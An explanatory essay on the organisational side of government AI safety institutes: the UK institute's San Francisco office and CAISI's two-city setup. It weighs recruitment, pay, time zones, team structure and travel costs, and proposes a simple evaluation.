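UK AISI announced a second office, in San Francisco, on 20 May 2024, according to Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco*. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* explains that the institute wanted to hire more top talent, work closely with its American counterpart and get to know the wider AI research community. The institute then had just over 30 staff in London. National Technology News' *UK AI Safety Institute to open US office* reports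 that it planned to open the office that summer with a small technical team under a research director. Judging by Darlington, putting a senior person there from the start was sensible.

It is unclear whether the San Francisco office is operating in 2026, or how many people have ever worked there. The AI Security Institute listed eight openings on its job board in mid-October 2026, and at least seven were in London. Its careers page lists cities where recruits may be able to get a desk, including Darlington but not San Francisco. The office could still be open, since a small team with no vacancies would not appear on either page.

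The institute has built up its technical staff, apparently mostly in London. A Bay Area office would give it more engineers to choose from, but pay, an advantage in Darlington, would be a disadvantage there. British salaries that look generous in the North East of England look poor beside those of San Francisco's AI companies. An employee who wanted a new job without moving house would also find few British government departments nearby.

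Time zones would be a problem too. San Francisco is usually eight hours behind London, so if both offices worked from nine to five, London would close as San Francisco opened. Someone would have to start early or stay late for every joint meeting. Washington and San Francisco are three hours apart, so offices there with the same hours would overlap for five hours a day.

CAISI has those two offices, but how it divides its staff and six teams between them isn't public. It has reasons to be in both cities, since NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, and it also briefs federal officials. Its $10 million a year might pay for forty people, or about twenty in each city if they were split evenly.

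If CAISSI split every team between the two cities, each team would have about three people in each city. Losing one person's knowledge to a resignation would hurt a group that small, and half of each team would work thousands of miles from its leader unless the team had two leaders. CAISSI could instead keep each team in one city, for example with frontier assessment in San Francisco and chemistry and biology in Washington. Team members would then see each other every day, but the people who test models might rarely meet the officials who use the results.

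Flights between the offices would cost comparatively little. If each of the twenty people in San Francisco went to Washington four times a year, at $2,000 a trip, the total would be $160,000, or 1.6% of the budget. Duplicated jobs could easily cost more, because a single extra manager at $250,000 a year would cost more than all eighty trips.

There seems to be no published evaluation of either body's San Francisco office. NIST could do a simple one with records it probably already has, by comparing how long each office takes to fill a post, how many recruits turn down offers and how long staff stay. It would also need to ask the San Francisco staff whether they would have taken the job in Washington. If nearly all would have, the second office has added little to recruitment, and better contact with the companies would have to justify its cost.
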